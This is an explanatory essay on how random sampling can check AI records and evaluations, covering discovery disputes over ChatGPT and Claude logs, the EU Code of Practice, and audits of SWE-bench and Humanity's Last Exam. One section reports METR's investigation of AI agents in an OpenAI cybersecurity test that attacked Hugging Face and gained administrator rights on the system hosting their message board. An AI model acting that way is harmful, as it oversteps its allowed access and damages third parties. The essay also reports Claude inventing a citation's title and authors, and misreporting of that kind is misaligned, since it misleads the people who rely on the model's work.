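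If the publishers had received only the search results, they would have had to trust OpenAI's search to find every relevant conversation. A remainder test could have checked the search, but it would have required a lot of reading. Suppose the search found 600 relevant conversations and missed 200. A random sample of 3,000 from the remainder would contain none of the 200 about 97% of the time. The publishers would have had to read about 300,000 conversations to expect three hits. Since that is only 1.5% of the 20 million, the search results plus a random 300,000 might have been a reasonable compromise, if the publishers would accept an estimate based on three hits.

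The dispute continued after the orders. OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation. Wang called the data unusable at a hearing in January, and OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions a week later. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected books and articles. She postponed deciding whether to penalise OpenAI.

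In July 2026 the Times, the Daily News and 15 other media organisations filed a new motion asking for penalties (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In their brief, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the conversations they had chosen because it had since deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. According to the publishers, the replacements left the sample short of conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched material from the web, which is one way their articles could reach users. They also accuse OpenAI of telling the court that it had no tools to search its logs when it did. Much of the supporting evidence is blacked out in the public version of the brief.

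The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample for any purpose and to treat it as established that the logs contain, or would have shown, substantial and systematic copying of their work. OpenAI denies violating an order to preserve the logs or misrepresenting its ability to search them (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). It called the motion an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). At the start of November, the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, a decision without a full trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

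If the publishers' figures are right, the replacements could matter a lot, because relevant conversations are rare. The roughly 1.7 million missing originals would have contained only about 20 to 100 relevant conversations at the rates the publishers estimated for the logs as a whole. But if 0.1% of those originals were relevant, about 1,700 relevant conversations would be missing, more than the publishers expected to find in the entire sample.

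The item list had gaps even before the replacements. In *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551* (2025), Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered OpenAI to keep, from then on, all the logs it would otherwise delete, including those users had asked it to delete. She noted that OpenAI had acknowledged not retaining a fraction of its consumer conversations. People who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might have been more likely than other users to delete their conversations. A sample of the surviving logs cannot show whether that happened often.

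### The records METR received

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two employees of the AI evaluation organisation METR and a contractor from Redwood Research examine the records at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their access in unusual detail.

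OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with METR. The investigators spent six days on site over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and made unavailable to its own researchers too. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, except for the high-level description of the scope and terms.

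METR had less access than it thinks a thorough investigation needs. The Decoder reported that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. In this case, it interviewed staff and received a large set of transcripts, most with small gaps. How the behaviour arose in training was out of scope.

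OpenAI selected the transcripts. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 that it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps in a draft, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. It found these by searching for the name of a message board that the agents used during the test. The second selection was better for studying the agents' behaviour, because a search for signs of intrusion could miss agents that used the board without joining the attack.

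METR also received records from the message board, which let it check how complete the transcripts were. It drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this it concluded that the agents whose transcripts it had were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts captured a bit over 90% of that activity, because many were missing small parts.

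The check works because the board served as a second list of items, separate from OpenAI's selection of transcripts, although OpenAI supplied both. The check could not reveal an agent that never wrote on the board. METR found that agents had also communicated elsewhere, but thought only a small minority of the relevant messages were sent there. METR also had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, though it saw no sign of redaction.

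OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July, a week after the period under investigation ended. By then, agents had gained administrator rights on the system that hosted the board. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the messages in any important way but could not rule it out. If OpenAI had made a commitment to the board's contents on 13 July, METR could have checked whether anyone changed them during that week.

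## What a random sample shows, in numbers

The simplest result a checker can get from a random sample is that every item is sound. The larger the sample, the more the checker can infer from this result about the unopened items.

Suppose a share p of all the items is defective. One random item is then sound with probability 1 − p, and n random items are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the defect rate at which a clean sample would be a one-in-20 event, the checker sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for p:

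p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When a random sample contains no defects, the 95% upper bound on the defect rate is the highest rate that would still have given the checker at least a 5% chance of drawing such a sample. At this confidence level, a clean sample of 59 items rules out a defect rate of 5%, 299 items rule out 1%, and 2,995 items rule out 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of items gives nearly the same bound.

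The size of the dataset hardly affects these figures unless the sample is a large part of it. A checker needs 59 clean items whether the dataset has 10,000 items or 10 million. If the dataset has only 100 items, 45 clean ones are enough, because they are almost half of the dataset.

A checker that plans to allow for one defect in its sample needs 93 items rather than 59 to rule out a defect rate of 5%, and 473 rather than 299 to rule out 1%. All these figures assume that the item list is complete and that the parties agree on what counts as a defect.

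### Five samples per evaluation

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) asks for far fewer samples. Developers that sign the Code give the AI Office "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs" from each relevant evaluation (safety and security chapter, Measure 7.3, point (1)(f)). They include these in the report they must write before releasing a model.

If the AI Office checks five random transcripts and finds no defects, it can rule out only defect rates above 45%, with 95% confidence. If a tenth of the scores in an evaluation were wrong, five random transcripts would contain no wrong score 59% of the time.

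The Code's stated purpose for the five samples is to help outsiders interpret the results and understand the risks, and they are much better suited to that. A reader can see what the tasks look like, how the model approaches them and how strictly the developer scores the replies. Five transcripts will also usually reveal an error that affects most of an evaluation. For example, if the scoring software rejects correct answers because of their format in 60% of transcripts, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the five will show the problem.

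The AI Office could also pool the samples. A developer that reports 40 evaluations would supply 200 transcripts, five from each. If all 200 are sound, the average defect rate across the evaluations is probably below 1.5%. But a third of the scores in one evaluation could still be wrong, because five transcripts drawn from it would all be sound 13% of the time.

If the AI Office asks for more, signatories must provide a "sufficiently large number" of random samples. The measure doesn't define "sufficiently large", but the AI Office could do so by specifying the defect rate it wants to rule out. For a rate of 1%, it should ask for at least 299 transcripts. It should also ask for a say in how they are drawn, because the measure leaves that to the developer and prescribes no method.

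### Why samples miss rare items

Suppose someone has planted ten items with false answer keys in a dataset of 1,000. A random sample of 100 will miss all ten about 35% of the time. A checker who saw a clean sample would conclude that the defect rate is below 3%. That is correct, because the rate is 1%, but the checker still wouldn't know that the ten items exist.

The checker would have to read 258 items to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten false keys, and 950 if there were only one. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to look for a single transcript in which a model did something dangerous. A targeted search is usually better, if the checker knows what to search for and can trust whoever runs the search. The Code partly allows for this by also requiring developers to hand over any particular transcripts that materially inform the understanding of a risk, but this relies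 on the developer to recognise them.

### Concord v. Anthropic

The lawsuit in which Anthropic had to hand over 5 million records produced an unusually well-documented argument about sample size. Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023. They allege that it copied song lyrics to train its Claude models and that the models then reproduced the lyrics for users. The case covers about 500 songs, and the evidence includes Claude's conversations from 22 September 2023 to 22 March 2024.

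Both sides accepted that Claude's typical use could be relevant, even beyond the 500 songs, but Anthropic could not practically run broad searches over all the records. In the *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* (March 2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California required Anthropic to search the records for each distinctive song title within 20 words of "lyrics". For Claude's use in general, she ordered a "statistically significant sample" of prompts with their outputs, from before and after the lawsuit began.

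She also ruled in advance that Anthropic could not dispute that the sample represents the full six months of records. This is a preclusion, a rule that stops a party from later disputing a stated point. It binds only Anthropic, which is justified because Anthropic holds the records. It could otherwise have waited for the results and, if it disliked them, claimed that the unopened records looked different, which the publishers could not have checked. Anthropic can still argue about what the sampled conversations mean, such as whether two lines of a chorus count as lyrics.

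The parties could not agree on a sample size. In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), Anthropic proposed 1 million records and the publishers proposed 24.5 million. Both sides used a 95% confidence level and assumed that 0.006% of the records, or 6 in 100,000, were requests for lyrics. The publishers accepted that rate only for the sake of argument.

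### Where the numbers came from

The disagreement was about relative error, which is the margin of error divided by the rate. If the rate is 0.006%, a relative error of 25% means a range from 0.0045% to 0.0075%.

To calculate it, let p be the true rate and n the number of records in the sample. The rate in the sample will vary by chance around p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard deviations of p. Dividing that distance by p gives the relative error, r:

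r = 1.96 × √((1 − p)/(pn))

Squaring both sides and solving for n, with z for 1.96, gives the required sample size:

n = z²(1 − p)/(p r²)

Anthropic's data scientist Olivia Chen (2025), in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal*, relied on this formula. It looks more complicated than it is. When p is tiny, 1 − p is almost exactly 1, and pn is the number of lyric requests (or "hits") that the sample should contain, so that

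relative error ≈ 1.96/√(expected hits)

The estimate's precision therefore depends almost entirely on the number of hits, and halving the error requires four times as many hits. The table shows the results for the two proposals and for the sample size the judge eventually chose.

| Sample | Records | Expected hits | Relative error | Range around 0.006% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's proposal | 1 million | 60 | 25% | 0.0045% to 0.0075% |
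| The judge's order | 5 million | 300 | 11.3% | 0.0053% to 0.0067% |
| The publishers' 5% error, by the formula | 25.6 million | about 1,537 | 5% | 0.0057% to 0.0063% |

The formula gives a sample of 25.6 million records for a relative error of 5%, but the publishers asked for 24.5 million. They may have applied the standard correction for a sample that makes up a noticeable part of its population. With that correction, the formula gives 24.5 million for a dataset of roughly 570 million records. That size is consistent with Chen's description of "hundreds of millions" of records, but the exact number is under seal and this explanation is a guess. Chen did not apply the correction, which makes almost no difference for a sample of 1 million.

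### Which side had the better argument

If the only aim was to learn how often users asked for lyrics, 1 million records would probably have been enough. A judge would be very unlikely to decide the case differently because the rate was 0.0075% rather than 0.006%.

Anthropic also argued that the publishers were inconsistent, because their complaint alleged that "literally millions" of Claude records contained the word "lyric", yet they now wanted a sample designed for very rare events. If lyric requests were common, a small sample would be enough. At a rate of 1%, a sample of a million records would contain 10,000 hits, and the relative error would be 2%. But a record can contain the word "lyric" without being a request for lyrics, so the two positions don't strictly contradict each other.

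But the publishers wanted to study more than one rate. They argued that assuming a single rate was too simple because the records contain many types of prompt and output, some much rarer than others. I don't think the arithmetic in Anthropic's proposal answers this objection. If Claude refused a tenth of the lyric requests, for example, a sample of 1 million records would contain about six refusals, with a relative error of 80%. A sample of 5 million would contain about 30, with an error of 36%, which is still large.

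The publishers also argued, less convincingly, that 1 million records were too few to capture rare events, such as Anthropic's founder using Claude to search for their lyrics. If the dataset had 300 million records, a random sample of 1 million would have a 1 in 300 chance of including a particular conversation, and a sample of 24.5 million would still have only about a 1 in 12 chance. Requesting the founder's conversations directly would be a better way to get them than enlarging the sample.

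### The struck paragraph and the 5 million records

In paragraph 9 of her declaration, Chen wrote that statisticians widely accept the 25% error for very rare events. One of her citations linked to a real article but gave the wrong title and authors. Anthropic's lawyers had used Claude to format the citation, and Claude had invented both. Concord Music Group (2025) objected that the article mentions margins anywhere from 10% to 50%, not the 25% that Anthropic proposed.

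In the court's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (May 2025), van Keulen struck paragraph 9 and wrote that the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration. The error did less damage to Anthropic's calculation, because anyone can check the formula Chen gave in paragraph 5 and the calculation for a rate of 0.006% in paragraph 12. Her claim that 25% is the accepted standard depended much more on the literature, and no formula can settle how much error is acceptable.

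At the hearing, the publishers' expert accepted errors from 5% to 25%, and Chen from 10% to 50%. The judge took the overlap, 10% to 25%, as statistically valid and settled on about 11.3%, which corresponds to 5 million records. She said this balanced the burden on Anthropic against the needs of the case, but did not explain why she chose 11.3% rather than, say, 15%. Five million is five times Anthropic's proposal and about a fifth of the publishers', so it may have been a round-number compromise.

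### Equal halves from unequal periods

Van Keulen ordered 2.5 million random records from the period up to 18 October 2023, the day the publishers sued, and 2.5 million from the period after. The first period lasted 27 days and the second 156, so if people used Claude equally often throughout, the first period holds about 15% of the records but supplies half the sample.

Anyone who wants a figure for the whole six months therefore has to reweight the two halves of the sample. Suppose 0.012% of the records before the lawsuit were lyric requests, and 0.004% of those after it. Pooling the sample gives 0.008%. Weighting the first rate by 27/183 and the second by 156/183 gives the correct figure, about 0.0052%, so the pooled figure is more than 50% too high.

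The weights should come from the number of records in each period, not the number of days. Chen said Claude's user base was changing rapidly. If it was growing, the first period's true weight is below 15%.

Reweighting also reduces precision somewhat. If the rate was the same in both periods, the relative error for the whole six months rises from 11.3% to about 13.8%, because most of the records belong to a period that supplied only half of the sample. But the parties can compare the two periods much more reliably. Each half of the sample should contain about 150 hits, for an error of 16%. If Anthropic had drawn 5 million records evenly from the six months, only about 44 hits would have come from before the lawsuit, with an error of almost 30%. The comparison matters because the publishers say that Anthropic adopted its guardrails, the measures that stop Claude from reciting lyrics, only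 after the lawsuit.

Two months before she chose this design, the judge had barred Anthropic from denying that the sample is representative. Pooled without weights, the sample is not representative of the six months. Anthropic could presumably still insist on the correct weights, since they concern how the sample is used. But a party facing such an order would be wise to ask for the weighting in writing before it accepts the design.

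### The publishers' own prompts

The publishers' investigators had also been testing whether Claude would recite lyrics, so some of their prompts could turn up in a sample meant to show what ordinary users do. Chen had warned about such testing in the days around the filing. Splitting the sample equally between records from before and after the lawsuit made the problem worse, because an earlier record was nearly six times as likely to be sampled as a later one, again assuming constant use.

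Even a modest number of test prompts could distort the results. If the dataset has 300 million records and the investigators obtained lyrics 1,000 times in the 27 days before the lawsuit, the sample would include about 56 of the investigators' records. The first half of the sample should contain only about 150 lyric requests, so the investigators could have accounted for a large share of them.

Anthropic had already asked for all the investigators' prompts, including the ones that failed to produce lyrics. The publishers had handed over only the 4,659 prompt-output pairs they relied on. In her May order, van Keulen refused Anthropic's request as too broad, because the prompts could reveal how the publishers' lawyers thought about the case.

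By October 2025, the publishers planned to use both the sample and their own tests to argue that Claude's guardrails did not work. Van Keulen decided that, in fairness, Anthropic must be able to show how often the guardrails did work. She ordered the publishers to count their own prompts in the sample and state how many had produced lyrics and how many had not. Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025) records the argument that followed. Anthropic wanted the same three numbers for a separate set of about 15,000 records, which it had found by searching for the titles and lyrics of the songs in the case. The publishers refused, arguing that the set was not a random sample and that the numbers would be misleading.

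The publishers were right that nobody can infer Claude's typical behaviour from records chosen for matching particular songs. But they also wanted to use third-party users' records from that set as evidence of infringement. Anthropic asked them to agree not to use the 15,000 records to argue that the guardrails were ineffective, and they also refused that. Their position would be easier to defend if they had claimed only that Claude recited particular lyrics to particular people, since that doesn't depend on what share of all records contain lyrics.

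*Split decision*, a post on the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, describes a further ruling in December, in which Van Keulen ordered the publishers to produce all the prompts and outputs from their investigation after the lawsuit began, including the failures. The post explains that obtaining lyrics with 1% of prompts is quite a different finding from obtaining them with 100%.

### What became of the sample

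In March 2026 the publishers asked the court to decide part of the case without a trial. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), they base their proof of copying in Claude's output on their own investigation. They say Claude produced exact or nearly exact lyrics for all 499 songs now in the case when investigators asked for them. They argue that this is enough to establish infringement as a matter of law, which would make the share of ordinary users who ask for lyrics irrelevant.

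The publishers also cite Anthropic's records of Claude reciting lyrics to users, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Infringement on a massive scale*. Individual records can prove that this happened, but the publishers would need to know how often it happened to show that it was typical. That frequency could matter more to fair use, where the court considers harm to the market for the songs. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* lists a 21 October 2026 hearing on both sides' motions.

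The sample's design has since spread. In July 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Anthropic to preserve more than 500 million prompts and outputs in a dispute over song lyrics (Mealey's, *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says*, 2026). Half are random records from before 28 January, and half are from between then and 24 March. Anthropic must also keep every record from that time containing certain relevant terms. This combination seems sensible because the random records can be used to estimate rates, while the search terms catch rare conversations that a random draw would probably miss.

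OpenAI borrowed the Concord formula for a different purpose, which it fits less well. In June 2025, it drafted the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *[Proposed] Order Re* (2025) for its dispute with the news publishers, to test whether the conversations users delete differ from those they keep. OpenAI proposed to draw 5 million rows from all the conversations in one month and another 5 million from those that users had neither deleted nor marked as temporary. It would then count how often each sample mentioned the publishers or a paywall. If the publishers did not claim a material difference, or claimed one and lost, OpenAI's duty to preserve the deleted conversations would end.

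Comparing two rates takes more data than estimating one. Suppose that users delete 10% of conversations and that the deleted ones contain the search terms twice as often as the rest. If the terms occur in 0.006% of the rest, OpenAI should expect about 330 hits in the first sample and 300 in the second. But two samples with identical rates would differ by more than 48 hits one time in 20, so a difference of 30 could easily be due to chance. If the terms occurred in 0.1% of the rest, the expected difference would be 500 hits, far more than chance would explain. A sample size copied from another case may therefore be more than enough or far too small, depending on how common the terms are, which nobody has measured yet.

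### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

In all these examples, the parties fix the sample size in advance. This creates unnecessary work if the first few hundred items already give a clear answer, and it tempts the checker to keep reading if the result falls just short. A checker that finds one defect in 59 items will be tempted to read another 34, because one defect in 93 would also have ruled out a defect rate of 5%. If those 34 contain a second defect, it might go on to 124 items, where two defects are allowed. Each test alone has at most a 5% chance of passing a dataset with a defect rate of 5%, but a checker that uses all three in turn will pass it about 9% of the time.

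Sequential sampling lets the checker look at the result after every item without this problem. The checker keeps a running score of the evidence, starting at 1, to compare two possible defect rates. In this example, they are an unacceptable 5% and an acceptable 1%.

1. If an item is sound, multiply the score by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, because sound items are slightly more likely when the defect rate is 1%.
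2. If an item is defective, multiply the score by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, because defects are five times as likely when the rate is 5%.
3. If the score reaches 20, stop and reject the 5% rate.

If there are no defects, the score reaches 20 after 73 items. Each defect divides the score by five, and the checker needs about 39 more sound items to make up for that. With one defect, the checker would stop after about 113 items.

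The threshold of 20 limits the risk of error to 5%. If the true defect rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.2, which is exactly 1. The score then behaves like money in a fair game, where a player who starts with $1 has at most a one-in-20 chance of reaching $20, however long they play. If the defect rate is above 5%, the average multiplier is below 1 and the chance is even lower.

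The 73 items are more than the 59 a checker would need with a fixed sample and no defects. The extra 14 are needed so that the checker can continue after finding a defect. If the true defect rate is 1%, the checker will need about 120 items on average, but could need several hundred with bad luck.

Election officials use the same idea in risk-limiting audits. They draw paper ballots at random until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, and count all the ballots by hand if it never is. Suppose a candidate has reportedly won a two-way race by 55% to 45%. Each ballot for the winner multiplies the evidence against a tie by 0.55/0.5, or 1.1, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.9. If the reported result is right, the officials will need about 600 ballots on average for the evidence to reach the threshold of 20, whether in a town of 10,000 voters or a state of 10 million.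 Financial auditors use a version called stop-or-go sampling.

The full hand count matters because the score may never reach 20. In the example with defect rates of 1% and 5%, the score tends to fall whenever the true rate is above about 2.5%. A dataset with a 3% defect rate is better than the unacceptable 5%, but the test will usually fail to show this. The parties should agree on a maximum number of items and on what happens when the checker reaches it, such as a full review or a finding that the developer has not supported its claim. They should also use the seed to fix the order of the items, so that the holder cannot open the most favorable ones first.

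A similar approach could have avoided much of the argument in Concord v. Anthropic. Because relative error depends on the number of hits, the judge could have ordered Anthropic to keep drawing random records until it had found 300 lyric requests. This would have given a relative error of about 11.3% without anyone having to assume a rate of 0.006%. Anthropic would have needed only about 30,000 records if the rate was 1%, but about 50 million if it was 0.0006%, so it would no doubt have wanted a limit on the number of records.

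## Disputes over whether an item or a score is right

A developer and a regulator can read the same 300 randomly drawn transcripts and report different defect rates. Suppose the developer finds 3 wrong scores and the regulator finds 12. The developer will report 1% and the regulator 4%, and neither has made a mistake in the arithmetic. A larger sample would only measure the two rates more precisely. They first have to find out what they disagree about, and there are three possibilities:

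- The answer key. The key to a chemistry question says 34 grams, and the regulator's chemist says 38.
- The grade given to an output. Both sides accept the key and the rules, but differ on whether one particular reply, which declines to help and then names a useful chemical, is a refusal.
- The scoring rule. The developer counts all half-answers as refusals, and the regulator thinks that none of them should count.

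Evidence can usually settle a dispute about an answer key. For example, a chemist can redo the calculation behind a chemistry answer. A wrong key affects more results than a wrong grade on one transcript, because every model that takes the test is scored against it. A dispute about the grading rule can affect hundreds of grades, and rereading the transcripts will not resolve it, since both sides may already agree on what happened in each one.

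### OpenAI's audits of two coding tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model is given a description of a fault and changes the code. It succeeds if the change passes hidden tests, which serve as the answer key. OpenAI built the set in 2024 from an older one, after three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In about 49 of those, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One problem asked that a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests failed any solution without a function named `get_annotation`.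 In about 26 others, the tests covered work that the description didn't ask for. One description mentioned a single fault, but the tests checked three because the original programmers had fixed all three at once.

The 59.4% defect rate applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct solutions make models fail, so flawed problems were much more likely to be audited. If the engineers judged the 82 problems correctly, at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. The audit did not cover 362 problems, and if 5% of those are also flawed, the total is 100, or 20%.

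The selection also favoured finding unfair tests over lax ones. Lax tests let faulty solutions pass, so most tasks with lax tests would be among the 362 that o3 usually solved. Some tasks with unfair tests may also be among the 362, because a model that saw the original solution in training can supply a function name that nobody could have guessed. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

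The finding embarrassed OpenAI as the maker of the benchmark. But OpenAI also sells models that the benchmark scores, and it benefits if the test is to blame for the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The arithmetic supports OpenAI to some extent, because if no model could solve the 82 flawed problems honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why. Software screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, a researcher made the final decisions, and this review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI summarises the two results as about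 30%.

These percentages have the right denominator, but nobody rechecked the 445 tasks that the software cleared. A remainder test would have taken little work. If engineers had read 59 of the 445, chosen at random, and found nothing wrong, OpenAI could have said with 95% confidence that the screening had missed no more than about 22 broken tasks.

The engineers and the agents also disagreed about what was wrong. Their categories overlapped in 74% of the cases the agents had flagged. The engineers chose lax tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. Strict tests lower a model's score and lax tests raise it, so two reviewers could agree that 30% of the tasks are broken and still disagree about whether the score is too high or too low.

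"Broken" also cannot mean "impossible to pass". The best models passed 587 tasks, or 80.3%. If 249 tasks are broken, 482 are sound, so a model that passed 587 must have passed at least 105 broken ones.

OpenAI's estimate covers less than half of the benchmark. Scale AI, which made the benchmark, lists 1,865 tasks on its *SWE-Bench Pro* page, of which 858 are held out and 276 come from private companies. OpenAI did not audit these two groups, which may have similar faults. OpenAI was not the only one to doubt the benchmark. The Decoder reported that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June.

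### How many answers in Humanity's Last Exam are wrong?

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge, from mathematics to the humanities, designed so that the leading models of the time would fail. This design makes wrong answer keys more common, because a model that answers correctly appears to fail when the key is wrong.

Suppose experts submit 100 questions, ten of them with wrong answer keys, and models can answer 70% of the sound ones. If the test's makers keep only the questions on which models are marked wrong, they drop 63 sound questions and keep 27. They also keep all ten bad ones, unless a model happens to make the same mistake as the key. The share of wrong keys rises from 10% to 27%. Careful review could remove the bad questions, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are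 wrong*, the experts who reviewed that exam's questions spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check the answers fully. The makers of FrontierMath, another very hard test, also had to correct errors.

The figure of 29% comes from FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes FutureHouse's audit of 321 chemistry and biology questions, done with one of its own agents and independent experts. FutureHouse found that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The defect rate is therefore about 30% if the doubtful answers count as right and about 50% if they count as wrong. FutureHouse had an interest in showing that its agent could find errors, but anyone can look up the research it cites.

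The exam's makers, who had a reputation to defend, then checked a health-focused subset themselves and reported a disagreement rate of 18%. The rate rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Much of the gap between their estimate and FutureHouse's may therefore come from how many experts have to object before a question is flagged.

In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues from Alibaba and its Qwen model team reviewed all 2,500 questions. They confirmed 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 (46%) and left 689 as uncertain. Not all the revised items had incorrect answers. Some revisions corrected only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which doesn't affect a model's score. The uncertain group includes questions from fields where the researchers thought they could not verify answers reliably.

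The corrections raised models' scores by roughly 8 to 12 points, with GPT-5.2, for example, going from 33.35% to 43.3%. The order of the seven models in the results table stayed the same, except that the corrections separated two that had been tied. A customer who only wants to know which model is best could therefore ignore the dispute about the answer keys, but it would matter to a regulator whose rules apply to models that score above 40%, because GPT-5.2 crosses that threshold only with the corrected answers.

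Alibaba's own model gained 8.2 points, less than four of its six rivals did, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. The method could still favour corrections that raise all models' scores. The researchers ran several models on each question and treated disagreement with the answer key as a sign of a possible error. This check would miss a wrong answer in the key that matched the models' usual mistake, and correcting that answer would have lowered their scores. Human experts also reviewed the questions and made the final decisions, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

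### Blind double grading and a third grader

Before the parties argue about individual items, they can measure how often they disagree through blind double grading, in which two people judge the same items without seeing each other's grades. They should not see the holder's grades either, because it is easier to accept an existing grade than to work out a new one. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers had to form their own view of a task before reading the software's analysis of it.

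*MisleadQA* (2026) tests how models cope with misleading context. The researchers chose a sample of 150 of their 959 items before grading began. Two graders passed 149 of them and disagreed on the other, and the researchers reported the disagreement as it stood before anyone resolved it. The graders came from the researchers' own group and assumed that the underlying facts were correct. The result is therefore good evidence that the items follow the intended design, but no evidence that the answers are true.

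A high rate of agreement can also be misleading when defects are rare. Suppose two graders each flag 12 of 300 transcripts, with only six in common. They agree on 288 transcripts, or 96%, but on only a third of the 18 that at least one of them flagged. The parties should report both figures, since the second measures how well the graders agree about defects.

A neutral third person can decide the 12 cases on which the two graders disagreed. If she finds defects in seven of them, the total is 13 defects in 300 transcripts, or 4.3%. Both sides should approve her before the grading starts, or draw her name from a list they have both accepted, because afterwards each will know which candidate it prefers. As in a remainder test, she should also receive some unmarked transcripts on which the first two graders agreed. These may reveal mistakes that both graders made.

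The audit by Zhai and colleagues used part of this design. Two outside teams proposed corrections independently, but internal experts, who were not neutral, made the final choice. Even a neutral grader is of limited help in a dispute about the scoring rule. If the parties have not decided whether half-answers count as refusals, the grader must decide, and another grader might choose differently.

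### Letting the holder do most of the grading

Grading is often expensive, especially when each item takes an expert an hour. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, study how a checker can leave most of this work to a holder it does not trust. The simplest version works like this:

1. The holder claims a rate, such as the share of replies that are harmful. The replies and the scoring rule are now fixed.
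2. The checker picks 1,537 items at random, and the holder grades them all and hands over the grades.
3. The checker confirms that the rate in these grades is close to the claimed one.
4. The checker picks 59 of the 1,537 at random, opens them and grades them itself.

If the grades are honest, a random sample of 1,537 items estimates any rate to within 2.5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. By rechecking 59 of the grades, the checker has about a 95% chance of finding a false one if the holder falsified 5% of them. If the holder falsified fewer, it cannot have moved the rate by more than 5 points. A checker that finds no false grades can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is within 7.5 points of the rate in the holder's grades. Using only its own 59 grades, it would have a margin of about 13 points.

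The amount of work depends on the tolerated gap, g, which is the difference between an error small enough that the checker should accept the claim and one large enough that it should reject it. If the checker should accept a claim off by 2 points and reject one off by 12, g is 0.10. The holder's work grows as 1/g² and the checker's as 1/g, so halving the gap quadruples the number of grades for the holder and doubles it for the checker. Couteau and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor.

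For a claim about rare failures, the gap has to be small. A gap of 10 points is useless to a regulator that wants to know whether a model refused 99% or 97% of 10,000 dangerous requests. But the developer has already graded all 10,000 transcripts, so its figure has no sampling error. The regulator therefore needs to recheck only 299 grades, and find no errors, to rule out an error rate of 1% in the grades.

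The method works only if the checker can open any item it picks, through someone with clearance if necessary. Otherwise, the holder could refuse to open the items with false grades. The holder also has to hand over its grades before it learns which items the checker will open, or it could falsify grades only for items that won't be opened.

### When honest graders disagree

In the simple version, a single mismatch exposes the holder. This is unfair if the two sides sometimes disagree in good faith. Couteau and colleagues therefore let the holder and the checker grade by different standards. On a share ρ of the items, their scores may differ by any amount, and on the rest by at most γ. The mean mismatch is then at most

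κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ

For yes-or-no grades γ is zero, so κ is simply the share of items that the two sides would grade differently.

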